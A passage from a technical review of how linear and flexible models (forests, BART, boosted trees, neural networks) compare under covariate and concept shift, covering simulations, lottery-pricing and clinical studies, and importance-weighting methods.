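Worst-case theorems need the same caution. Lin and colleagues cite a result in which a linear estimation rule is nearly as good as any method, including nonlinear ones, in the worst case. They point out that "linear" there describes how the rule uses the data and doesn't mean that its predictions follow a straight line. Kernel ridge regression is linear in that sense because each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, but it can fit curves.

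### Four ways to change the winner

No simulation from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare neural networks, BART, random forests and linear regression as covariate shift grows. Each of the studies above covers only some of these models.

| Study | Linear or logistic regression | Random forest | BART | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayram and Ahmed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
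| Buriticá and Engelke | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Covariate shift* | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Nobody can combine the rows into one ranking, because the truths, shifts and sample sizes differ. A calculation with the line and the bins shows how far these choices can move a result. Let the true function be

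$$f_b(x) = -x + b\,\max\big(0,\,x-\tfrac12\big).$$

The number $b$ is the size of the bend in the middle of the range. The true function is a straight line at $b=0$, levels off on the right at $b=1$, and is the V at $b=2$. As $b$ grows, the fitted line's squared bias on the target grows like $b^2$, while the binned model is hardly affected. Above some value of $b$, the binned model therefore has the lower target error.

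| Design | Source cases | Noise variance | Source share on the right | Bins | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 1 | 1/6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| More noise | 500 | 4 | 1/6 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Untuned bins | 500 | 1 | 1/6 | 10 | 2.2 |
| More data | 5,000 | 1 | 1/6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| More data, less overlap | 5,000 | 1 | 1/100 | 4 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the target has 99 percent of its cases on the right. In the other rows it has 5/6.

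For the V with $b=2$, the bins predict better than the line at the baseline, but the line predicts better if the noise variance is 4 or if the researcher leaves the number of bins at ten. When the true function levels off and $b=1$, the result depends on sample size, with the line predicting better with 500 cases and the bins with 5,000. Each of these results would be correct, so a paper could support either model by reporting only one of them.

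Default settings matter more here than Bayram and Ahmed expect. They accept that other settings would change their numbers but argue that their conclusions would stay the same. That is plausible for their noise-free data, where scikit-learn's default of a fully grown tree does no harm. With noise, increasing the number of bins from four to ten was enough to reverse the result for the V. Linear regression has no comparable setting, so defaults tend to hurt flexible models more.

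When overlap worsens and the source share on the right falls from 1/6 to 1/100, the tipping point moves only from 0.6 to 0.8, because the line's added bias and the bins' added variance partly offset each other. The error at the tipping point rises about tenfold, from 0.004 to 0.04. Poor overlap is therefore mainly a problem for both models, and it favours one of them only when the bend is in a middle range.

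### What a fair design would vary

A fair comparison would start with true functions ranging from linear to strongly curved, to show where one type of model overtakes the other. Some of these functions would continue their trend beyond the data, some would level off and some would turn back. The comparison would also shift the target along inputs with linear effects and along inputs with curved effects, since Bayram and Ahmed and *Covariate shift* each shifted mainly the input with a curved effect, and Buriticá and Engelke got a different ranking when they shifted $x_4$.

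An informative synthetic experiment would increase the shift in steps until the source and target distributions no longer overlap, and repeat each step for several sample sizes and noise levels. Model size and the number of inputs also matter, as Tripuraneni and colleagues and Mallinar and colleagues showed in their work on overfitting, so a study that fixes both could give a misleading answer.

Most of the simulations above draw the source inputs independently, so correlated inputs need a separate test. Cai, Klausch and van de Wiel (2024), in *A Semi-supervised CART Model for Covariate Shift*, point out that a tree conditions on one input at each split, so its choice of split depends on how all the inputs are distributed. Suppose the outcome depends on blood pressure alone and age closely tracks blood pressure in the source. A tree may split on age instead, and its predictions will then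 be wrong in a target where age no longer tracks blood pressure. A correctly specified linear regression can separate the two effects if the source contains enough patients who depart from this pattern, though its estimates will be noisy.

*Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (Young and Bühlmann, 2026) studies forests that weight repeated measurements on the same patient or school to account for their correlation. The best weights depend on the target distribution, and weights chosen by likelihood or cross-validation on the source data can perform arbitrarily badly after a shift. Nearly all simulations miss this problem because they use independent cases.

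To compare methods fairly, experiments should also tune each one on source data only, with a similar budget, and give the linear model a few curved terms that an analyst might reasonably add. Predicting the training average is a useful baseline, since it beat both the line and the bins on the V. The results should include each model's error on both the source and the target, because the percentage lost alone can mislead. Logistic regression lost almost nothing on the four-input sine rule, even though it predicted no better than chance.

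## Do linear models hold up better on real data?

In real data, researchers neither choose nor know the relationship between inputs and outcome, and it may change along with the inputs. The best evidence that simple models transfer better comes from two studies, one on how people value lotteries and one on scientific measurements. Results from broader benchmarks and tests in new hospitals are more mixed.

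### Valuing lotteries in 44 groups of people

Andrews and colleagues collected data from 14 experiments in which people put a price on simple lotteries. Each lottery pays $z_1$ dollars with probability $p$ and $z_2$ dollars otherwise. The models predict the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a person values as much as the lottery. The data cover 44 subject pools, each with 72 to 8,906 answers. Thirty of the pools come from one study that ran in 30 countries.

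The flexible models were a random forest and kernel ridge regression with the Gaussian similarity, and both used $z_1$, $z_2$ and $p$ as inputs. The alternatives were two economic models of how people choose under risk. Cumulative prospect theory predicts the price

$$v^{-1}\big(w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1-w(p))\,v(z_2)\big), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma},$$

where $v(z)$ is $z^\alpha$ for gains and $-(-z)^\beta$ for losses. The function $v$ lets each extra dollar count for less than the last, and $w$ lets people overweight or underweight probabilities. Expected utility theory takes probabilities at face value and has a single parameter for how quickly extra money loses its appeal.

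Neither economic model is linear, but both are tightly structured. If a lottery has no losses and both its prizes grow tenfold, both models predict that its price will also grow tenfold. By contrast, a forest's predictions level off beyond the largest prize in its training data, and a kernel regression's predictions return to zero.

Within a single pool, the flexible models predicted better. In tenfold cross-validation, the forest and kernel regression each had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. The gains were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the forest's.

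Andrews and colleagues then trained each model on one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile range for each of the three measures of loss defined at the start, computed here from root-mean-squared errors.

| Model | Raw error, dollars | Shortfall | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
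| Prospect theory, all four parameters | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Prospect theory with $\alpha=\beta=1$ | 2.48 to 17.19 | 1.02 to 2.47 | 1.00 to 1.53 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

If future pools arise in the same way as these 44, the error of a new transfer has at least an 86 percent chance of falling within the stated range. The ranges have similar lower ends, so the choice of model matters little when the transfer is easy. At the upper end, the raw errors of the flexible models are about twice those of the linear models.

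The forest still beat prospect theory in about 35 percent of the transfers, mostly by small margins. Its losses were sometimes huge, and in the worst case its error was almost 33 times that of prospect theory. The economic models' main advantage was therefore that they avoided very large errors.

### Why the flexible models transferred worse

Overfitting is an obvious possible explanation for the forest's failure, because a forest can learn quirks of one pool that do not recur in another. Andrews and colleagues tested this by regrouping the data from the 30-country study. People priced the same 28 lotteries in 29 of the pools and 24 of those lotteries in the other, so the inputs were nearly identical across pools and only people's answers differed. In this comparison, the ranges of raw error were indistinguishable across the models. If the forest had failed because it learned the quirks of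 a pool, it should have failed here too.

The opposite regrouping combined the answers from all countries and treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as a separate population. Every population then had the same people but a different lottery, which is covariate shift without any overlap. The economic models transferred far better than the forest and kernel regression, by a wider margin than in the original comparison. Training on three or five lotteries instead of one reduced all the models' errors, but the economic models still did better.

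Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery that pays 10 dollars or nothing with equal chances, which people value at 3 dollars. Expected utility fitted to this one observation predicts about 10.9 dollars for a lottery that pays 20 dollars with a one-in-ten chance and 10 dollars otherwise. A decision tree fitted to the same observation predicts 3 dollars for every lottery. If the true value is 11 dollars, the tree's squared error is 64 and expected utility's is close to zero.

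They also tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's error without using the prices that people gave for the lotteries. Always predicting the average ratio gave a mean squared error of 2.57, and a model that used features of the training and test lotteries reduced it to 0.76. The most informative feature was whether the larger prize varied at all in the training pool. In three pools it did not, and only the probabilities differed between lotteries.

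The forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's error on the 129 transfers from those three pools and 1.43 times on the other 1,763. So about 7 percent of the transfers account for more than two fifths of the average ratio's excess over 1. An analyst could recognise such a pool before fitting anything by checking for an input that never varies in the source, since a forest cannot learn that input's effect.

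This is strong evidence that extrapolation was the main problem, but it does not rule out some overfitting. In the 30-country study, each lottery had roughly 60 to 200 answers per pool, so a forest that memorised the average answer to each lottery memorised little noise. Some of the other pools were much smaller. The test with single lotteries is also extreme, because a forest trained on one lottery can only predict a constant. Andrews and colleagues still regard flexibility as a likely factor, but not as a complete explanation.

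Tuning did not make the flexible models transfer as well as the economic models. When Andrews and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation within the training pool, transfer was worse than with the default settings, so they used the defaults, under which the forest's trees grow without a depth limit. When they trained on three pools at a time and tuned by holding out whole pools, the forest's range of errors narrowed considerably, but the economic models kept a smaller lead.

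The study contains no ordinary linear regression. A regression on $z_1$, $z_2$ and $p$ would do badly, because a lottery's value depends on the product of prize and probability. A regression on the lottery's expected value, $pz_1 + (1-p)z_2$, might do well. The closest model in the study is prospect theory with $\alpha=\beta=1$, which is linear in the prizes but not in the probability. It transferred about as well as the full version. The result therefore supports models whose structure suits the problem, and a linear model in the raw inputs may or may not be one of them.

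### One-feature regressions on scientific data

A more direct test of straight lines comes from Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*. They used nine datasets of between 158 and 4,175 cases, with outcomes such as the melting point of compounds, the strength of concrete, the noise of airfoils and the weight of fish. For each dataset they repeated the following steps on 20 different splits:

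1. Divide the cases into training, validation and test sets. In ten of the splits the division is random, which tests interpolation. In the other ten, an algorithm first groups the cases into 3 to 10 clusters with similar inputs, and whole clusters go to one set or another, which tests extrapolation.
2. Create new features by raising inputs to various powers or taking logarithms, and by multiplying two to five of the results together. Do this 500,000 times.
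3. Keep the one feature that correlates most strongly with the outcome in the validation set.
4. Fit a straight line to that feature on the training set, fit a random forest and a neural network to all the original inputs, and score all three on the test set.

The winning feature is usually far from linear in the original inputs. For concrete, one of the best was

$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2}\cdot\text{days}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2}\cdot\text{water}^{3/2}}.$$

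Across the whole dataset this feature explained 67 percent of the variance in strength, while the best original input explained 24 percent.

Muckley and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the outcomes in the test set, so a model that scores 1 does no better than always predicting the test average.

| | Random splits | Held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, one-feature line | 0.67 | 0.81 |
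| Median error, forests and networks | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Share of comparisons in which the line won | 13% | 40% |

The linear model had twice the error of the flexible models in interpolation but only about 5 percent more in extrapolation. The gap narrowed mainly because the flexible models' error more than doubled, while the linear model's rose by about a fifth. None of the models extrapolated well, since a score of 0.77 leaves about 60 percent of the variance unexplained. Part of the rise in error probably comes from how it is scored, because outcomes within a cluster tend to vary less than outcomes in the whole dataset, so the same error in the original units gives a higher score.

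The results differed greatly by dataset. For fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, the linear model nearly always beat the forests and networks in extrapolation. These datasets had the best features, which typically explained more than 85 percent of the variance. A fish's weight is roughly proportional to a product of powers of its dimensions, so a linear model using such a product as its feature can, unlike a forest, predict a weight greater than any in the training data. For the band gap of crystals, the melting point of compounds and the formation energy of conductors, no simple feature worked as well, and the linear model had about twice the error of the forests and networks even in interpolation.

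The comparison is hard to interpret, partly because the forests and networks ran with default settings. For the network, this meant one layer of 100 units and at most 200 passes through the data. Muckley and colleagues chose the defaults because tuning often improves interpolation but worsens extrapolation, a concern that the lottery study supports. Still, a network may not finish learning from a small dataset in 200 passes, and a careful analyst would probably have got better results from it.

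The other difficulty is how the linear model's feature was chosen. In the extrapolation test, the validation set came from different clusters than the training set, so the chosen feature had to work outside the training data. The forests and networks got no comparable help. When Muckley and colleagues added the feature to the flexible models' inputs, those models extrapolated as well as before or better in most cases. The linear model's success may therefore owe as much to the feature as to its linearity.

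The search also had a drawback for the linear model. The fish dataset has 158 cases, so its validation set could contain as few as 16. If the 500,000 candidate features had been independent random noise, the best of them would have explained about 80 percent of the variance in 16 cases by chance. The real candidates resemble one another and are related to the outcome, so the problem is milder, but a search this large will sometimes pick a feature that fits only by chance.

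### Benchmarks with natural shifts

Benchmarks built from surveys and administrative records cover more ordinary prediction problems, but the largest leaves out linear models. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and several techniques designed to withstand shifts, on 15 yes-or-no tasks. Each task has a natural shift between training and testing, such as a new region, a new school or a different type of insurance.

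Tuned boosted trees lost accuracy on every task. They lost 1.3 percentage points when predicting incomes in another region and 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which such models had a statistically significant loss, so the benchmark cannot show how often flexible models transfer without one.

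Methods that were more accurate on the source were generally more accurate on the target, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods. Source accuracy and the change in how common the outcome is together explained 99 percent of the variation in target accuracy. Most of that variation is between easy and hard tasks, not between methods on the same task, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. It also doesn't show which type of shift occurred, since a covariate shift towards older patients makes deaths more common even if the risk at each age stays the same.

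Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models of the same kind as TabPFN on three of the TableShift tasks. The models' AUROC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the target data than on the source data. The losses were largest in predicting high lead levels in children's blood when the target households differed in poverty from the source households, and smallest in predicting voter turnout in the American South from data on the rest of the country. Models with higher source scores tended to have higher target scores too. Loza and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so the results do not show whether logistic regression would have done better or worse.

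For TabPFN, the gap between the average score and the worst-served group's score within a population can be larger than the loss from moving to another population. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports its scores across Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. The average score was 79.6 when the model trained and predicted in the same state and 78.2 when it predicted in a different state, a drop of 1.4 points. The score for the worst-served group was 66.8 in the same state, about 13 points below the average, and 64.2 in a different state.

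Two other studies include logistic regression, and neither found an advantage for it. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. They divided each population into four groups, for instance by sex and race, and recorded each model's accuracy in the group where it did worst. Logistic regression did not beat the best tree ensemble on any dataset, and methods designed for robustness or fairness did so on only two. This is a fairly mild test of covariate shift, because all four groups were present in the training data.

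Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods, with 200 configurations each, on seven pairs of source and target populations. Tree ensembles were competitive on the target in six of the seven pairs. They lost about as much accuracy between source and target as logistic regression and the other methods did, so their lead on the target probably came from their better fit to the source. The ranking of the methods also changed from pair to pair.

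One of the seven pairs isolates covariate shift. Liu and colleagues used Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. About 80 percent of people in the source were aged 25 or under, compared with about 20 percent in the target. Boosted trees lost 11.2 points of accuracy, all of it because of the change in inputs. Across all methods and configurations, accuracy on the source predicted accuracy on the target well, with an $R^2$ of 0.84. The correlation was much weaker for pairs in which the relationship between inputs and outcome changed a lot, with an $R^2$ of 0.19 for incomes in California and Puerto Rico.

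### When the relationship changes too

Most natural shifts in such data are not pure covariate shifts. To separate the two causes, Liu and colleagues used a decomposition that compares populations only where both have cases. Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ when outcomes follow the source relationship and the target relationship. Let $S$ be a shared population with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is small wherever either population is rare. Then

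$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_P]}_{\text{relationship}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

The middle term holds the inputs fixed and changes only the relationship between inputs and outcomes, so it measures concept shift. The last term uses target outcomes at inputs that may be rare in the source. If the relationship differs at those inputs, the decomposition attributes the resulting loss in performance to covariate shift, so it can understate concept shift when the source and target overlap poorly.

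Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87 percent of them, though the paper gives the share as 80 percent elsewhere. They suspect that missing variables are the cause. An income model's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 71.4 percent when they moved it from California to Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well a person speaks English reduced the fall to 2.1 points. The same variable made no significant difference in a move from California to South Dakota, where English is probably not what separates the two labour markets.

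*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) also attributes $Y|X$-shifts in tables to missing variables. An image usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so the label for a given image rarely changes when the mix of images does. A row in a census table, however, leaves out much of what determines a person's income.

Concept shift can mislead a linear model as badly as a flexible one. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hidden variable affects both the input and the outcome and differs between populations. Suppose the outcome is $x - 2u$, where $u$ is the hidden variable and is nearly constant within each hospital. At hospital A both $x$ and $u$ are around 0, and at hospital B both are around 5. Within each hospital, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of $x$. The average outcome is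 0 at hospital A and −5 at hospital B, so a line through the pooled data has a slope of about −1. Within each hospital, this line ranks the patients in reverse order.

A linear model can still have an advantage under concept shift if the part of the relationship that changes is the nonlinear part. Lin and colleagues derive a condition for this. They assume that the inputs have the same distribution in the source and the target, and write the true average outcome in each as

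$$m_s(x) = \ell(x) + g_s(x), \qquad m_t(x) = \ell(x) + g_t(x).$$

The linear part $\ell$ is common to both populations. The remainders $g_s$ and $g_t$ have no linear component, meaning that their average product with every linear function is zero. With unlimited data, a flexible model learns $\ell + g_s$ from the source and a linear model learns $\ell$. On the target, the noise is the same for both, and their excess errors are

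$$\text{flexible: } \mathbb{E}\big[(g_t - g_s)^2\big], \qquad \text{linear: } \mathbb{E}\big[g_t^2\big].$$

Expanding the square and subtracting gives

$$\text{flexible} - \text{linear} = \mathbb{E}[g_s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[g_s g_t].$$

The linear model therefore has the lower error if

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g_s g_t]}{\mathbb{E}[g_s^2]} < \frac12.$$

If the target has the same curve as the source but at a fraction $c$ of its strength, then $A = c$. The linear model misses a curve of strength $c$, and the flexible model overestimates the curve's strength by $1-c$, so they do equally well when $c = 1/2$. If the curve disappears in the target, $A = 0$, and if it turns upside down, $A = -1$.

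Finite data raise the threshold. Let $V_F$ and $V_L$ be the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and the linear model. If these errors do not line up with the parts of the target curve that each model misses, the linear model has the lower expected error when

$$A < \frac12 + \frac{V_F - V_L}{2\,\mathbb{E}[g_s^2]}.$$

The V-shaped example shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose the inputs keep their source distribution and only the relationship changes. The nonlinear part then has $\mathbb{E}[g_s^2] \approx 0.017$. With 500 cases, the variance is 0.020 for the ten bins and 0.004 for the line, so the threshold is 0.96, and the line predicts better unless nearly all of the bend carries over. With 1,100 cases, the threshold falls to 0.71. These figures ignore the small bias of the bins.

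This result concerns concept shift and does not support linear models under pure covariate shift. If the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same, a flexible model that has learned it has no excess error on the target, and a linear model cannot beat that. Under covariate shift, a linear model can do better only through lower variance or better extrapolation, as in the earlier examples. Lin and colleagues note that their equations no longer hold without modification if the distribution of inputs also changes.

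Hidden variables can produce the instability that the condition describes. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus $aU$, where $U$ is not recorded. The best prediction from the inputs then includes $a\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid X]$, the average of $U$ among cases with those inputs, multiplied by $a$. If hospitals differ in how the recorded inputs relate to $U$, this term changes even though the effect of $U$ does not. A linear model helps only if the linear part of this term stays stable. Simple trends can change as well. In the Dresden and Boston records, oxygen settings were associated with lower mortality in one city and higher mortality in the other.

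Imperfect measurement can also make relationships look more linear than they are. Lin and colleagues model a true state $Z$ and its recorded value $X$ as jointly normal with correlation $r$. If the outcome is a mixture of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher components in $Z$, the component of degree $k$ is multiplied by $r^k$ when expressed in terms of $X$. With $r = 0.7$, the linear component keeps 70 percent of its size, the quadratic 49 percent and the cubic 34 percent. A flexible model therefore has less to gain from noisy records than from accurate ones. However, a purely quadratic relationship becomes weaker without becoming linear.

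### Clinical models in new hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so moving a model from one to another usually involves both kinds of shift. In the Dresden and Boston study, logistic regression lost the least accuracy, but an explainable boosting machine was more accurate after the move. Neither linear nor flexible models were consistently better in recent studies.

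All kinds of model commonly perform worse on new data. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had tested their models on independent data. In those that had, AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1, especially for models trained at a single hospital. In *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), the AUROC of three models predicting death from sepsis with liver injury fell by 0.066 to 0.106 at a new centre in China.

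Three studies from 2026 compare logistic regression with flexible models on outside patients. *Construction and validation of a 28-day mortality prediction model for refeeding syndrome* tests the same models on two groups of patients, one from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, and one from a hospital. Refeeding syndrome is a dangerous disturbance of blood salts that can occur when severely undernourished patients start eating again. *An interpretable machine-learning model for early prediction of acute kidney injury* covers 1,772 patients with multiple injuries, drawn from eICU, a database of many US hospitals. *Leveraging machine learning models to forecast pediatric allergic rhinitis exacerbation risk* uses data on pollution and other exposures to predict when children's allergies will flare up. The table gives AUROC on the outside patients.

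| Outcome and test population | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in refeeding syndrome, MIMIC-III | 0.809 | 0.583 | 0.762 | – |
| Death in refeeding syndrome, hospital | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.748 | – |
| Kidney injury after trauma, eICU | 0.678 | – | – | 0.709 |
| Allergy flare-ups, second group of children | 0.71 | – | 0.60 | 0.72 |

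The refeeding syndrome rows show that results from one test population are weak evidence of how well a type of model transfers. On MIMIC-III, the random forest did little better than guessing. At the hospital, the same forest did as well as logistic regression, and XGBoost had the highest score, although the confidence intervals of all three overlap widely.

The allergy study is too small to show whether flexible models transfer worse than linear ones. XGBoost's score fell from 0.75 in cross-validation to 0.60 in the second group, and logistic regression's fell from 0.81 to 0.71. The second group contained only 50 children, and the 95 percent interval for logistic regression ran from 0.50 to 0.92. None of the differences between models was statistically significant. The study would have needed several hundred children to reliably detect a difference as large as 0.11.

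Flexible models may gain so little in many clinical studies because the studies use few inputs. In *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* (2026), XGBoost had only a limited advantage over logistic regression on the same eight inputs, which allow few complicated interactions. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which the gains from machine learning in predicting kidney injury depended on the study's quality, how it tested the models and which method it used for comparison. Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which machine learning did not consistently beat logistic regression in clinical prediction.

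The failure of logistic regression in the sepsis demonstration does not recur in any of the three comparisons in the table. This may be because moving a model between hospitals changes many inputs at once, and a change in any one of them may do little damage.

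## How should a model be chosen, trained and checked when the covariates will shift?

An analyst without target outcomes can still estimate the density ratio and use it to retrain a model with importance weights. Whether this helps depends on the kind of model.

### Importance weighting step by step

1. Pool the source and target inputs and train a classifier to predict which population each case came from.
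2. Convert the predicted probabilities for the source cases into density ratios $\hat w(x_i)$, with the formula that Tuwani and Beam used to compare hospitals.
3. Fit the prediction model to the source cases by minimising $\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,(y_i - \hat f(x_i))^2$.
4. Compute the effective sample size, $(\sum_i \hat w_i)^2 / \sum_i \hat w_i^2$.

*Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that any classifier that outputs probabilities can be used to estimate the density ratio. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that logistic regression gives the right ratio if both populations belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions. If two normal populations differ in spread as well as in mean, the regression needs squared terms. A flexible classifier can memorise the source cases and give them all weights that are too small, so it should score each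 source case with a fit that left that case out.

In the V-shaped example, the 500 source cases have an effective sample size of about 119 because their weights are uneven. About 417 cases have a weight of 0.2 and about 83 have a weight of 5.

Correct weights average 1 over the source and make the weighted source average of any input equal its target average. An analyst can use these conditions to check the weights. If the weighted Dresden patients were still lighter on average than the Boston patients, the weights would be wrong. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, build such conditions into a network that estimates the ratio. They also distinguish the bias caused by a wrong ratio, which more source data does not remove, from the instability caused by a few very large weights.

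Adding an input to the classifier never raises the large-sample effective sample size, as Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. Suppose the V-shaped example had a second, independent, normally distributed input that has no effect on the outcome and whose mean shifts by one standard deviation. Including it would divide the effective sample size by $e \approx 2.7$, from 119 to 44. If the means of ten independent normal inputs each shifted by one standard deviation, 100,000 source cases would have an effective sample size of about five.

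Analysts should therefore compute weights only from inputs that affect the outcome. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that weighting on a summary of the inputs can give a lower target error than weighting on all of them, if the summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome. Leaving out a relevant input brings back the bias that weighting is meant to remove.

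### Which models gain from weighting

In the V-shaped example, weighting brings the straight line closer to the best line for the target but raises its variance, because the fit now depends mostly on the 83 cases on the right. A compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which brings extreme weights closer to 1. The table gives the line's excess error on the target, calculated from large-sample formulas that are only rough at 100 cases.

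| Weights | Squared bias | Variance | Error, 100 cases | Error, 500 cases | Error, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | $4.0/n$ | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Square root of the ratio | 0.021 | $4.8/n$ | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Full ratio | 0.017 | $6.4/n$ | 0.081 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

Weighting cuts the error by a third with 500 cases, but full weighting does slightly worse than none with 100. If the truth were $-x$, there would be no bias to remove, and full weighting would raise the error at 500 cases from 0.008 to 0.013. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' proof that the unweighted fit is close to optimal when the model is correct. Their guarantee for the weighted fit also requires the density ratio to have an upper limit.

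*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* reports the same pattern in simulations with a linear model that omits cubic terms and an interaction. Ordinary least squares did well when cases were few and noisy, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell. The paper then predicts American birth weights in 2024 from samples of 50 to 200 births in 2016. At all four sample sizes, full weighting did worse than no weighting. With 50 births, its squared error averaged 0.014 above that of the best method in each repetition, compared with 0.011 for ordinary least squares and 0.010 for an average over fits with different powers. These differences are small, since birth weights in kilograms have a variance of roughly 0.3.

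Weighting does not change the predictions of the ten bins. Every case in a bin has the same weight, so the weighted average outcome equals the ordinary one. The bins fit each arm of the V separately. A straight line cannot fit both arms, so the weights determine which arm it fits better. In general, weighting mainly helps models that are too restricted to fit the true relationship everywhere.

A simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) supports this. Weighting improved a kernel model limited to quadratic curves, which could not represent the true function, but made no difference to one that allowed cubic curves, which could. Flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance when a kernel allows only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*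 proves that in such cases unweighted kernel ridge regression converges to the best approximation under the source distribution, and the weighted version to the best one under the target distribution.

A decision tree chooses its own cuts, and weighting changes them. Cai and colleagues first select the inputs that best predict the outcome, estimate weights from those inputs, and then grow a weighted tree. To prevent extreme weights, they keep each case's estimated probability of belonging to the target between 0.05 and 0.95, so no case gets odds above 19. In their simulations, weighted trees performed nearly as well as trees trained on target outcomes when the target covered a narrower range than the source. Weighting helped less when the target had shifted to one side, although trees with regressions in their leaves did better in that case.

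Cai and colleagues also trained a tree on 415 lymphoma patients to predict which of 190 others would survive two years without the disease progressing. These 190 target patients were older, and weighting moved the tree's age cutoff from 53 to 66. The AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.655, close to the 0.660 of a tree trained on the target patients. With only 190 patients, the improvement could be due to chance ($p = 0.059$).

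A single tree has more to gain from weighting than a larger ensemble, because it has only a few cuts to place. In simulations by Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, weighting raised BART's error except where overlap was poorest. They also trained BART on 5,675 Flemish students to predict the financial literacy of 3,976 students in French- and German-speaking Belgium, and weighting made little difference to its performance.

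Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights changed deep neural classifiers early in training, but that the effect faded once the network had separated the classes in its training data. A network that can push the loss of every training case towards zero will do so whatever the weights, which then mainly affect the order in which it fits the cases. An L2 penalty on the network's coefficients and batch normalisation restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They weighted cases by class rather than by inputs, but the same argument applies to density ratios.

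Either stopping training early or changing the loss can preserve the effect of the weights. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) explains the first method with a simplified model of training. For the second, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that weights keep their influence on linear classifiers if the loss falls polynomially rather than exponentially as a case moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. However, preserving the effect of the weights is useful only if weighting lowers the target error, and unweighted networks had lower error than weighted ones in all 18 settings of the regression simulations described earlier.

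### Validation that imitates the shift

Importance-weighted cross-validation needs an adequate effective sample size. Another way to imitate the shift is to hold out whole groups of cases, such as all patients from one hospital or all records from the latest year, and test the model on them.

To see what such a test can and cannot measure, suppose that in the V-shaped example an analyst with 500 source cases holds out the whole right half and trains both models on the left half. The binned model extends its last bin's value to the right, as a tree would. The table compares the excess errors in this test with those on random source cases and on the real target.

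| Test | Straight line | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| Random source cases | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Right half held out | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Real target, after training on all source cases | 0.046 | 0.053 |

The models perform equally well on the random test. On the held-out test the bins look five times better than the line, but on the target the line is slightly better. Removing the right half leaves the tested model with no cases there, so it must extrapolate, whereas the final model has a small sample of 83. Held-out groups should therefore be about as far from the rest of the data as the target is. An analyst can also remove only part of a group from the training data.

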